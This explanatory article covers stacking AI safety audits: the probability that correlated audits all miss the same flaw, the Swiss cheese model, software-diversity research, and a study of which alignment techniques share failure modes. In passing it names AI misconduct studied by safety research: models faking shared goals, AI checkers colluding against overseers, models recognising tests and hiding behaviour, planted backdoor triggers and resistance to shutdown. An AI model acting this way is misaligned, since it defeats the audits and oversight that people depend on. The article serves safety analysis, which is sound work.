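# Stacking independent AI safety audits and when uncorrelated safety measures reduce risk

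## What it means to stack independent safety audits

Stacking safety audits means putting the same artificial intelligence (AI) system through several audits, in the hope that one will find a dangerous flaw that another missed. In an audit, an auditor examines an AI system or its developer to find safety problems before they cause harm. The auditor may be an outside firm, a government institute or a team inside the company, and may attack the model with hostile prompts, read its training records or interview staff. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "frontier AI auditing" more narrowly, for rigorous outside checks on the leading developers that draw on non-public information.

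An audit's miss rate is the probability that it fails to find a dangerous flaw that is present. A joint failure occurs when every audit in a set misses the same flaw. Stacking audits helps only if joint failure is less likely than a miss by one good audit, which depends on how strongly the audits tend to miss the same flaws.

John Maxwell gave a toy example in an online discussion of AI safety. Suppose a system has three safety measures, each with a 60% chance of working when an accident threatens, and one working measure is enough to keep the system safe. If the measures succeed or fail independently, all three fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so at least one works about 94% of the time. If they are perfectly correlated, they all work or fail together, and the chance of safety is 60%, the same as with a single measure.

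If three audits each have a 40% chance of missing a dangerous flaw and are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 16% after two audits and 6.4% after three. If they are perfectly correlated, it stays at 40%, although the developer pays for all three and can show three clean reports. Most real sets of audits probably fall between these cases, depending on their correlation, which measures, from -1 to 1, how much two audits tend to miss the same flaws. These percentages apply only to systems that contain a dangerous flaw. If one system in ten contains one, a single audit leaves 4% of all systems with an undetected flaw, and three independent audits leave 0.64%.

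Adding layers widens the gap between the risk when failures are independent and the risk when they are correlated. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all fail together is one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is 10%, ten times that of the single technique. Multiplying the ten failure rates without evidence about correlation could therefore understate the risk by a factor of a billion.

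### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese picture

Defence in depth, a staple of nuclear engineering, means using several protections so that safety holds even if some of them fail. The definition in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Defense in depth* includes "multiple independent and redundant layers", so that safety never depends on one layer alone, however robust. Redundancy and independence are separate requirements, and the NRC (2016) lists them separately. Redundancy means that more than one component does the same job, such as several pumps in place of one. Two pumps on the same power line are redundant but not independent, because a power cut stops both.

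According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), AI developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after release to limit the damage when any one safeguard fails.

The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compared each layer of defence in depth to a slice of Swiss cheese. Some layers are machinery, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns. Others are people, such as surgeons and control-room operators, or procedures. Every slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hazard that slips through one slice normally runs into the next, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

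*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the Swiss cheese image to a pub in 1987, where the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and James Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, the head of Australia's air-safety bureau, suggested comparing the planes to slices of cheese a few years later.

The Swiss cheese model doesn't explain why holes line up. Suppose holes take up 40% of the area of each of three slices. If the holes are punched in each slice separately and at random, a skewer pushed through the stack has a 6.4% chance of touching no cheese. If the slices are stacked first and punched together, the chance is 40%. Inspecting the slices one at a time would not show which way they were punched. Punching them together corresponds to what safety engineers call a common cause, a single condition that makes several audits or safety measures fail together.

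The engineer Nancy Leveson, in a passage quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, objects that the Swiss cheese model assumes independent barriers and some randomness in whether the holes line up. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, describes the holes as aligning "by chance" and observes that the 2000 version dropped the causal pathways Reason had drawn in 1997. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins defends Reason in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023). He grants that barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but he denies that this is the model's fault. In his account, major accidents happen because barriers that should have been in place were not, and their absence can be traced to organisational causes, "possibly a small number" of them.

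Hopkins's defence rejects Leveson's reading of Reason but supports her worry about independence, because a few organisational causes behind several failed barriers are common causes. Reason's article does cover such dependence. It describes "latent conditions", which are decisions by designers, builders and managers that lie dormant for years and can weaken the defences. It also describes how the operators at Chernobyl switched off successive safety systems, so that one crew removed several layers in one night. Leveson's charge that the model assumes independence fits the drawing better than the text, but most people remember the drawing, which leads them to count slices. Dung and Mai have redrawn it for AI to show correlation. In one panel the holes match in every layer, in another a single shared hole lets one attack through, and in the last the holes differ enough that at least one layer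 stops each attack.

### Three meanings of "independent"

People who call two audits independent may mean that the auditors have no ties to the developer, that they use different methods and information, or that their misses are statistically unrelated. Two audits can have any one of these properties without the others.

Organisational independence means that the auditor has no financial, managerial or political ties to the party it audits. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move between industry and auditing. They also propose standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. They reason that a developer that wants to release a product quickly must also judge whether it is safe, and that its safety staff may come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early. Close-knit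 teams are also prone to groupthink, in which members keep their doubts to themselves. An outsider free of these pressures should miss less and be more willing to report problems. However, two auditors can both be independent of the developer and still miss the same problems.

Independence of method and information concerns how auditors work and what they can see. Nuclear engineers have long sought it in hardware. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) describes reactor protection systems whose separate channels measure different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow rate, so a condition that one channel misses may still show up in another. In audits, information matters as much as method, because two teams with quite different techniques will share a gap if both work from the same incomplete documents.

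Statistical independence is a property of audits' results, so no contract or work plan can guarantee it. Two audits are independent if one missing a flaw makes the other neither more nor less likely to miss it. The probability that both fail is the product of their miss rates only if this holds. Littlewood and Rushby report that careful experiments with separately developed software ruled out any presumption of independent failure. If two channels each fail once in a thousand demands, that does not justify claiming that the pair fails once in a million. They attribute this to variation in what they call difficulty, which for audits is the probability that an audit of a given kind misses a particular flaw. If one auditor has missed a flaw, the flaw is more likely to be a hard one to find, so a second auditor of the same kind is more likely to miss it too, even if the two have never met.

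Using different methods can weaken the link between failures, because a flaw that is hard for one method to find may be easy for another. *Conservative bounds for the pfd*, a paper on the probability of failure on demand, describes a result by Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showing that deliberately different methods can even make failures negatively correlated, so that both methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

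*Conservative bounds for the pfd* presents the result as possible but does not guarantee it for any particular pair of methods.

Two audits can be organisationally independent and still miss the same failure. Suppose a developer hires two firms that have no owners, staff or other clients in common and no stake in the developer. Both firms test the model with the same published set of dangerous requests, all in English. The model refuses every one, and both firms report that it is safe, but it would have complied if asked in Swahili. The second audit was certain to miss this too, because it used the same English requests as the first.

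In the second case, two teams at the same company report to the same manager. One team attacks the model with prompts in many languages, while the other searches the training data for signs of tampering. The first team finds the Swahili problem but misses a planted trigger phrase that makes the model write insecure code, because nobody on the team types the phrase. The second team finds the documents that taught the model the trigger, and does not find the Swahili problem. Together they catch both flaws even though they are not organisationally independent, but their shared manager could suppress both reports.

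### What stacking presupposes

Maxwell's 94% figure holds only if the audits are independent, they all look for the same danger, an alarm from any one of them is enough to call for action, and someone acts on it.

In the Swiss cheese model of safety, each slice is a barrier against a particular hazard. *Swiss Cheese Model*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, uses the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. Several barriers guard against this mistake, including a convention for marking left and right on X-rays, a rule that the surgeon signs the correct site on first meeting the patient, and a later check of that mark against the medical record. AI audits often do not overlap in this way. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, information security, and social effects such as addiction. If a developer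 commissions one audit for each, only one audit checks for each danger. The wider coverage is useful, but it does not lower the miss rate for any of them. The audits must also examine the same version of the system, since a model can change enough within days or weeks to make an earlier finding misleading.

Engineers call the second condition a 1-out-of-n rule because an alarm from any one of n audits is enough to stop or correct the system. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two protection systems. One runs on about 100,000 lines of software, and the other is much simpler and hard-wired. The reactor shuts down if either system signals a problem.

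The benefit of stacking audits depends on how many must find a flaw before the developer has to respond. Suppose three independent audits each find a flaw 60% of the time. Under a 1-out-of-3 rule, where one finding is enough, the developer must respond in about 94% of cases. If a majority of the audits must find the flaw, the figure drops to about 65%, slightly better than one audit alone. If all three must find it, the figure is about 22%, which is worse than using a single audit.

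The 1-out-of-n rule increases false alarms, which Littlewood and Rushby also note for reactors and aircraft. If each audit independently fails 5% of safe systems, about 14% of safe systems will fail at least one of three audits. After several false alarms, a developer may start waiting for a second audit to confirm a problem before it acts, which abandons the rule that made stacking the audits worthwhile.

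An alarm at Sizewell B shuts the reactor down, but an audit report reduces risk only if the developer acts on it. Developers sometimes do. Brundage and colleagues cite safety issues that British and American government testers found before release and that developers then addressed. But every audit depends on the developer's response, and adding audits does not necessarily make that response more reliable. Suppose each audit independently catches 60% of flaws, and the developer acts on half of the flaws reported, however many auditors report them. Three audits then lead to the correction of about 47% of flaws, while a single audit would lead to the correction of 60% if the developer always acted on its findings. Several reports of the same flaw may be harder to ignore than one, which would narrow the gap.

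### Audits and measures that prevent or contain harm

An audit finds flaws, but it makes a system safer only if someone acts on what it finds. Other measures act directly on the system or its surroundings. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is meant to prevent harm, while a filter on its outputs or a sandbox that cuts it off from the internet can contain harm that training failed to prevent. Maxwell argued for work on systems that people can safely interrupt, penalties for large side effects, and confinement, because the chance that these direct measures fail seemed to him fairly independent of the chance that an AI has learned the wrong values.

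The same probability reasoning covers audits and direct measures such as filters, because an audit can miss a flaw and a filter can let the resulting harm through. Harm occurs when every layer that could have stopped it fails, and the probability of that depends on how correlated the failures are, whatever the layers are. The NRC likewise expects nuclear plants both to prevent accidents and to limit the effects of those that happen. Safety professionals can overlook the second aim. Of the 85 people Perneger surveyed who said they knew the Swiss cheese model well, only 14 recognised that a procedure that lessens the consequences of an error counts as a slice.

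Combining audits with direct measures, such as sandboxes, may make their failures less correlated, since a sandbox can limit the damage from a flaw without recognising it. But both can still fail together if, for example, the engineers who build an output filter and the auditors who test the model work from the same list of known attacks, because an attack missing from the list can get past both.

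## The probability that every audit misses the same flaw

The miss rates of two audits and the correlation between their misses determine the exact probability that both miss the same flaw.

### The formula for two audits

Take a dangerous flaw that is present in a system. Let M₁ equal 1 if the first audit misses it and 0 if the audit finds it, and define M₂ in the same way for the second audit. The average of M₁ is the first audit's miss rate, p₁, and its variance is p₁(1 − p₁). The product M₁M₂ equals 1 only when both audits miss, so its average is the probability of joint failure. The covariance of M₁ and M₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

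Cov(M₁, M₂) = P(both miss) − p₁p₂

The correlation, ρ, is this covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the probability of joint failure if the failures are independent, and the second corrects for correlation. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) builds on the same relationship to describe cases where an AI system misses a fault and an AI auditor then misses it too.

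Suppose two audits each miss 10% of flaws and the correlation ρ between their misses is 0.3. The probability that both miss a flaw is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, or 3.7%, compared with 1% if the audits were independent. The second audit therefore misses 37% of the flaws that got past the first, although it misses only 10% of flaws overall. The relative gap grows as audits improve. If each audit misses 1% of flaws and ρ is still 0.3, the probability that both miss a flaw is about 0.31%, which is 31 times the figure for independent audits.

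Usually nobody knows ρ. The miss rates alone still set limits:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ the smaller of p₁ and p₂

The upper limit holds because both audits can miss a flaw only if the better one misses it. The lower limit matters when audits are poor. If one audit finds 30% of flaws and another finds 40%, together they find at most 70%, so both miss at least 30%. For two audits that each miss 10% of flaws, the probability that both miss a flaw can be anywhere from zero to 10%.

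Theory alone does little to narrow the wide range of possible joint failure rates. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) considers two programs that each fail once in 10,000 demands, where either one can keep the system safe. Even if we accept that the pair will fail together more often than independence predicts, they could fail together once in ten million demands, which would make the second program extremely useful, or once in 10,000, which would make it useless.

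The same limits restrict the correlation, ρ. Two audits with 10% miss rates that never miss the same flaw have a correlation of only −0.11, the lowest possible at those rates. If one audit misses 10% of flaws and the other misses 30%, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.51, even when the worse audit misses every flaw that the better one misses.

Knowing which classes of flaw each audit catches well can greatly lower the upper limit on the chance that both miss the same flaw. Suppose half of all flaws involve requests in rare languages and half involve tampered training data. One audit misses 2% of the language flaws and 58% of the tampering flaws, and the other misses 58% and 2%. Each audit misses 30% of flaws overall, so without the class-by-class rates, the upper limit on joint failure is 30%. But the better audit in each class misses only 2%, so the pair can miss at most 2% overall.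 Multiplying the overall miss rates gives 9%, which is too pessimistic here. *Design Diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports the same effect in data from a software experiment, where for some patterns of use the class-by-class limit was lower than the product of the two programs' failure rates.

### Why separate audits fail together

The standard explanation of correlated failure comes from a NASA memorandum about software, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985). Eckhardt and Lee imagined several teams writing programs to the same specification without contact. For each input, they defined the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would get it wrong. The matching quantity for audits is the difficulty of a flaw, θ, which is the proportion of all possible auditors who would miss it.

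Let two auditors of the same kind examine a system separately. For a flaw of difficulty θ, both miss with probability θ², since nothing connects their work. But nobody knows in advance which flaw the system contains, so the overall probability of joint failure is the average of θ² across the flaws that might be there. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. Writing E for the average over flaws and p for the miss rate, which is the average difficulty,

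P(both miss) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

The variance in how hard flaws are to find is never negative, so two audits of the same kind are, on average, at least as likely to both miss a flaw as they would be if their misses were independent. The two probabilities are equal only if every flaw is equally hard to find.

Suppose half of all flaws are easy, with a difficulty of 5%, and half are hard, with a difficulty of 55%. Each audit then misses 30% of flaws. If the misses were independent, the chance that two audits both miss a flaw would be 9%, but it is actually (0.05² + 0.55²)/2, or about 15%. If the first audit misses a flaw, the chance that the flaw is hard rises from 50% to 92%, and the chance that the second audit misses it rises from 30% to 51%. In the earlier formula, ρ equals Var(θ)/(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.3 here.

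Even audits with low miss rates can miss the same flaws far more often than independence would predict, if their misses are concentrated on a few flaws. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example in which all failures occur on 1% of demands and no program fails on the rest. A single program fails on 0.58% of demands. With a second program, the system fails only when both do, which happens on 0.37% of demands, about a third less. Multiplying the two failure rates, as if the programs failed independently, would give about 0.003%.

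These results are averages over all the audits of one kind that might have taken place. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs may happen to fail on entirely different inputs. Two particular auditors may likewise happen to miss entirely different flaws, but a developer choosing auditors in advance can't count on that.

### Flaws that every audit misses

With n audits of one kind, a flaw of difficulty θ escapes them all with probability θⁿ, so

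P(all miss) = E[θⁿ]

Adding audits shrinks this probability towards zero unless the flaw's difficulty is exactly 1, in which case the probability stays at 1.

Suppose a fifth of flaws are invisible to every audit, and each audit independently misses any other flaw 25% of the time. A single audit then misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40% of flaws, the same rate as in Maxwell's example. Three audits all miss the same flaw with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³ = 21.25%.

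| Number of audits | Joint failure if a fifth of flaws are invisible | Joint failure if audits are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 25% | 16% |
| 3 | 21.25% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 20.08% | 1.02% |
| 10 | 20.00% | 0.01% |

Adding more audits never brings the probability that all of them miss a flaw below 20%. A second audit is well worth having because it finds 37.5% of the flaws that the first one missed. But once three audits have missed a flaw, there is a 94% chance that it is one of the invisible ones, and a fourth audit would find it only about 4% of the time. A fourth clean report therefore adds almost nothing to the first three, however competent the auditors are.

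Ghanem and Al-Bander derive the same kind of floor using ideas from reliability engineering. In their model, an AI auditor shares components with the system it examines, such as the underlying model family, the safety training data or the software tools. A shared component makes both miss a fault with probability γ. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability q. If k parties share these components, they all miss the fault with probability γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ, which never falls below γ. One auditor built on different components beats any number of auditors with shared ones if the product of its miss rate and the system's is below γ. If both miss rates are 10%, this holds for any γ above 1%.

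That comparison assumes that the auditor with different components is fully independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that this is an assumption, because reviewers with no shared components can still find the same cases hard. Removing shared components lowers the floor, but every audit may still miss some flaws for another reason, for instance because a model recognises the tests and hides its behaviour.

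Many flaws may be very hard, but not impossible, to find. In that case, the probability that every audit misses the same flaw has no floor above zero, but it can fall very slowly as audits are added. The same mathematics applies to a language model's repeated attempts at a set of problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average failure rate falls only as a power of that number if enough problems have a success rate close to zero. For audits, this would mean that each doubling of their number cuts the probability of joint failure by a fixed proportion, whereas doubling the number of independent audits would square it.

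The correlation between pairs of audits doesn't determine how many flaws a larger group will miss. Two audits that each miss 10% of flaws, with a correlation of 0.5, jointly miss 5.5%. Ten such audits, with the same correlation between every pair, still miss 5.3% if about that share of flaws is invisible to all of them and each audit independently misses 5% of the rest. They miss only about 1.3% if the chance of being missed varies smoothly across flaws with the same average and variance (a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 0.9). Studies that measure only pairs of auditors therefore can't show how well a large group would do.

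For the same reason, a popular formula for summarizing correlated auditors can understate the chance that they all miss a flaw. Ghanem and Al-Bander take the formula from survey sampling. It counts n auditors with pairwise correlation ρ as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so when ρ is 0.5, any number of correlated auditors counts as fewer than two. They apply it to an earlier finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. But the formula is based on how much the average of the auditors' verdicts varies, which suits a vote or a score better than a 1-out-of-n rule. Two independent audits with 10% miss rates would both miss 1% of flaws. In the example with invisible flaws, ten audits that the formula counts as slightly fewer than two independent ones all miss more than five times as many.

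The floor also depends on the decision rule. Under a 1-out-of-n rule, where one alarm is enough, only flaws with a difficulty of 1 escape an unlimited number of audits. Eckhardt and Lee studied majority voting, in which the system fails on any input that most programs get wrong. A large audit panel that decided by majority would miss nearly every flaw with a difficulty above one half, including many that the 1-out-of-n rule would catch. Adding auditors to such a panel makes these flaws less likely to be detected.

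### Using different methods

Littlewood and Miller's result on deliberately different methods comes from *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), which extended the difficulty model by giving each method its own difficulty for each input. For two audit methods A and B,

P(both miss) = E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The variance in the earlier formula is now a covariance, which can be negative. If the flaws that are harder than average for method A tend to be easier than average for method B, the covariance is negative, and both methods miss the same flaw less often than they would if their misses were independent. If the same flaws tend to be hard for both, the covariance is positive, and both miss the same flaw more often than they would under independence.

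In their review of such models, Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real software system before measuring it. But they think it is reasonable to expect somewhat different things to be difficult for different methods. If the methods are equally reliable, this difference makes using two methods better than using the same one twice, even when the covariance is positive.

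The covariance is easier to measure for methods of finding flaws than for methods of writing programs, because a researcher can plant known flaws and record who finds them. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) measured it using data from an earlier experiment on railway signalling. Psychologists had trained computer science students either to check code by reading it or to test it by running it. The students examined two programs, each containing eight planted faults. After some exclusions, the data covered 27 checkers and 36 testers.

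The researchers measured how hard each fault was to find by checking as the proportion of checkers who missed it, and did the same for testing. They then calculated the share of faults that two examinations would both miss.

| Examinations | Missed in Program 1 | Missed in Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One test | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checks | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two tests | 28.2% | 32.9% |
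| One check and one test | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One check and one test, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In both programs, one check and one test did better than two checks, even though checking was the better technique on its own. Program 2 had a negative covariance, so the mixed pair also did better than independence would predict. In that program, 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers missed another. In Program 1 the covariance was slightly positive, so the mixed pair did slightly worse than independence would predict, but still better than two checks.

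The experiment supports the model less directly than the table might suggest. No checker and tester worked as a pair, so the joint figures assume that, for any given fault, a checker's miss and a tester's miss are independent. The participants were students, and there were only sixteen faults. The experimenters also chose faults that either technique could find, so the joint figures exclude faults that both techniques would always miss.

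Using two different audit methods is sometimes worse than using the better one twice. Littlewood and colleagues prove that if two techniques are equally effective when repeated, using each once is better than using either twice. If they are not equally effective, either choice can be better. Suppose one audit method misses 5% of one half of all flaws and 15% of the other half, while a second method misses 90% and 50% of the same halves. The covariance between their miss rates is negative, yet one audit of each kind would together miss 6% of flaws, while two audits with the better method would miss only 1.25%.

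The railway data also favour mixing techniques for a hypothetical new program with equal numbers of the two classes of fault, although the paper's own estimate slightly favours repetition. Using the average miss rate for each class, the paper estimates that two tests of the same kind would leave 19.2% of faults and a mixed pair of techniques 19.4%. It acknowledges that class averages make repetition look better than it is, because they leave out differences in difficulty among faults of the same class. Calculating from the individual faults, with the two classes weighted equally, raises the figure for repetition to about 23% and leaves the mixed pair at about 19%.

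### A stronger audit or a more independent one

A developer whose first audit misses 10% of flaws might choose between two candidates for a second. Candidate X also misses 10% of flaws, but its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the first audit, perhaps because it uses similar tests. Candidate Y misses 30% of flaws, but its misses are independent of the first audit's.

The probability that both audits miss the flaw is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% with X and 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% with Y. Although X is a much better audit on its own, Y is the better addition because it finds 70% of the flaws that the first audit missed, while X finds only 45%.

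The result depends on the correlations. X would match Y if X's correlation with the first audit fell to about 0.22, and would beat Y below that. Y would lose its advantage if its correlation with the first audit rose to about 0.18, which is not high, since variation in difficulty alone produced a correlation of 0.3 in the earlier example. Using a different method is unlikely to make an audit fully independent, so a developer shouldn't accept a much weaker audit just because its method is different. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about software in *Modelling software design diversity*. A pair of inferior but very different methods can beat a pair made from the best ones, but a different method can also be so unreliable that repeating the best method would be safer.

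The relevant measure of a second audit is the share of the first audit's misses that it finds. Researchers can estimate this share by planting flaws, but only the flaws that the first audit misses count. If they plant 100 flaws and the first audit misses 10% of them, only about ten are left for comparing the candidates. On average, X would find four or five of these and Y about seven, a difference that chance could easily hide or reverse. Telling the two apart with any confidence would take several hundred planted flaws, and these would have to resemble the real ones.

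### Doubt about whether a method works

Doubt about the audit method has the same effect as differences among flaws. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins tossed together under one of two conditions. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under the first condition and 60% under the second. Someone who doesn't know which condition applies should give each coin a 50% chance of tails. But the chance that both land tails is the average of 16% and 36%, which is 26% rather than 25%. The coins don't influence each other and are correlated only because the same unknown condition applies to both.

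The effect is much larger for an unproven audit method. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the method works, in which case each audit independently misses 10% of flaws, and a 20% chance that it finds nothing. From the developer's point of view, one audit misses a flaw with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 28%. Two audits both miss it with probability 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 = 20.8%, compared with 7.8% if the audits were independent. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.64 between their misses. Further audits by the same method cannot reduce the probability that all of them miss the flaw below 20%.

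This floor resembles the one set by invisible flaws, but its consequences differ. If a fifth of flaws are invisible, a developer that audits 100 flawed systems twice should expect both audits to miss the flaws in roughly 20 or more of them every time. If the doubt is about whether the method works at all, both audits miss the flaws in about one system when it works and in all 100 when it doesn't. A good safety record on some systems would then give no reassurance about the others, unless someone had established that the method produced that record.

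Testing an audit method on planted flaws can resolve at least some of the doubt about whether it works. If it finds some of the flaws, it is not useless, although it may still miss flaws unlike those in the test. More clean reports do not resolve the doubt, since a useless method also produces them.

Using a second method can also reduce the chance that every audit misses the same flaw. If two methods each have a separate 20% chance of finding nothing and otherwise miss 10% of flaws, the chance that both miss a given flaw is 7.8%, compared with 20.8% for two audits by the same method. Popov and colleagues similarly show that, in software development, requiring different methods holds up well in the worst case when nobody knows how reliable each method will be on a given project. The benefit disappears if both methods depend on the same doubtful assumption, such as that the developer's training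 records are complete. If that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that both audits miss a flaw is at least 20%, however different the methods look.

### The cost in false alarms

Under a 1-out-of-n rule, where one failed audit is enough to stop a system, three independent audits that each wrongly fail 5% of safe systems will together stop about 14% of them. Five such audits will stop 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

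Correlation between audits makes them more likely to all miss the same flaw, but it lowers the total false alarm rate. That total is 5% if all five audits raise false alarms on the same systems, and 25% if their false alarms never coincide. An audit similar to the earlier ones therefore adds little protection but few false alarms, while a very different audit is likely to add more of both.

Each additional audit wrongly stops more safe systems per flawed system caught than the one before. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems have a dangerous flaw, and each audit misses 40% of flaws and wrongly fails 5% of safe systems. The first audit catches 60 flawed systems and stops 45 safe ones. If all the audits are independent, the fifth catches only one or two flawed systems that the first four missed and stops about 37 more safe ones, or about 24 for each flawed system caught. If a fifth of flaws are invisible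 to every audit, as in the worked example, the ratio is about 156 to one.

An auditor who fails every system will never miss a flaw, so a miss rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that audit reports give both rates wherever someone has measured them.

A developer could keep the combined false alarm rate at 5% by asking each of five independent auditors to fail only about 1% of safe systems. Auditors would normally do this by demanding stronger evidence before raising an alarm, so they would miss more flaws. If the stricter standard raised each audit's miss rate from 40% to 60%, the five together would miss 7.8% of flaws instead of 1%. That is still far better than the 40% missed by one audit with the same 5% false alarm rate. If a fifth of flaws were invisible to every audit and each stricter audit independently missed half of the rest, the five together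 would miss 22.5%.

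## An analysis of which alignment techniques fail together

Calculating how often two safety measures fail together requires knowing the correlation between their failures, and for most AI safety techniques nobody has measured it. Dung and Mai instead looked for shared weaknesses by reasoning about the conditions under which each of seven alignment techniques would fail. Alignment techniques aim to make AI systems act as people intend. The study was posted in October 2025 and appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI.

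Dung and Mai looked for failure modes, which are conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Some affect only one family of techniques, such as debate between AI systems, which depends on truths being easier to argue for than falsehoods. They concentrated on general failure modes, which can defeat techniques that have little in common technically, because these could make a whole stack fail.

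### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

The study covers these techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) steers a model towards the kinds of answers that human raters prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces or supplements the human raters with an AI evaluator that follows a written set of principles.
- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will end up better at the task than the supervisor.
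- In AI debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system.
- Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed design for a system that explains observations and answers questions, but does not act in the world to pursue goals.
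- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, developers train a stronger AI on the combined result, and the cycle repeats.

The failure modes are:

- Safety tax: a technique costs so much, in money or performance, that developers are unwilling or unable to use it.
- Capability jumps: AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden leaps.
- Early deception: models develop a strong tendency to pretend to share human goals early in their training.
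- Collusion: AI systems that are supposed to check one another work together against their overseers.
- Emergent misalignment: training on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- Hard evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Dangerous generalisation: a model carries the lessons of alignment training into new situations in a harmful way, for example by being honest only in situations like those in training.

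In the table, "fails" means Dung and Mai think the technique has the failure mode, and "holds" means they think it does not. The preprint and the published version have the same entries.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
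| RLAIF | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| AI debate | Unclear | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Representation engineering | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Scientist AI | Fails | Unclear | Holds | Unclear | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Iterated amplification | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

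Dung and Mai give a short argument for each entry. RLHF fails once a model far exceeds human skill, because raters can no longer tell whether its answers are right. RLAIF is less limited by human skill, but they knew of no evidence that it works when the evaluator is much weaker than the model in training, so a large jump between generations could make it fail. Representation engineering holds in five columns, partly because it is cheap and does not rely on anyone's judgement of a model's answers. However, training with it might teach a model to deceive more skilfully. Scientist AI avoids early deception because a system without goals has no reason to deceive, but it would probably perform worse than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so developers have a reason not to use it.

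### Reading the table as a stacking problem

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation fail under the same conditions, so by this analysis combining them adds no protection. Adding RLHF to either adds protection only against collusion, which RLHF avoids because its feedback comes from many people rather than another AI. A developer that uses all three still has no protection in five of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the standard way of building models, in which developers train a model on a huge body of text and then align it. Only these three techniques and representation engineering clearly avoid the safety tax, so most of the options that avoid it fail together.

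AI debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Representation engineering still works in the face of capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment and hard evaluation, all of which cause debate to fail. Debate still works when there is early deception, which causes representation engineering to fail. But both fail if alignment training generalises dangerously, as do all the other techniques except Scientist AI.

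Representation engineering and Scientist AI share no failure modes, which is a reason to combine them. However, a developer that won't accept a high safety tax will not build a Scientist AI, leaving representation engineering without that second layer. It is also unclear whether the two techniques would work together, because Scientist AI requires a different architecture and training method.

Dung and Mai favour research on techniques that fail differently, based on their comparison of ten independent techniques with ten perfectly correlated ones. They would often choose such a technique over one that is more reliable by itself. They call for work on combining debate with standard training and adding representation engineering. They think public programmes are better placed than competing companies to pay for Scientist AI. They also recommend keeping some techniques in reserve in case models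 develop a new problem, such as resistance to being shut down.

### How much the table can support

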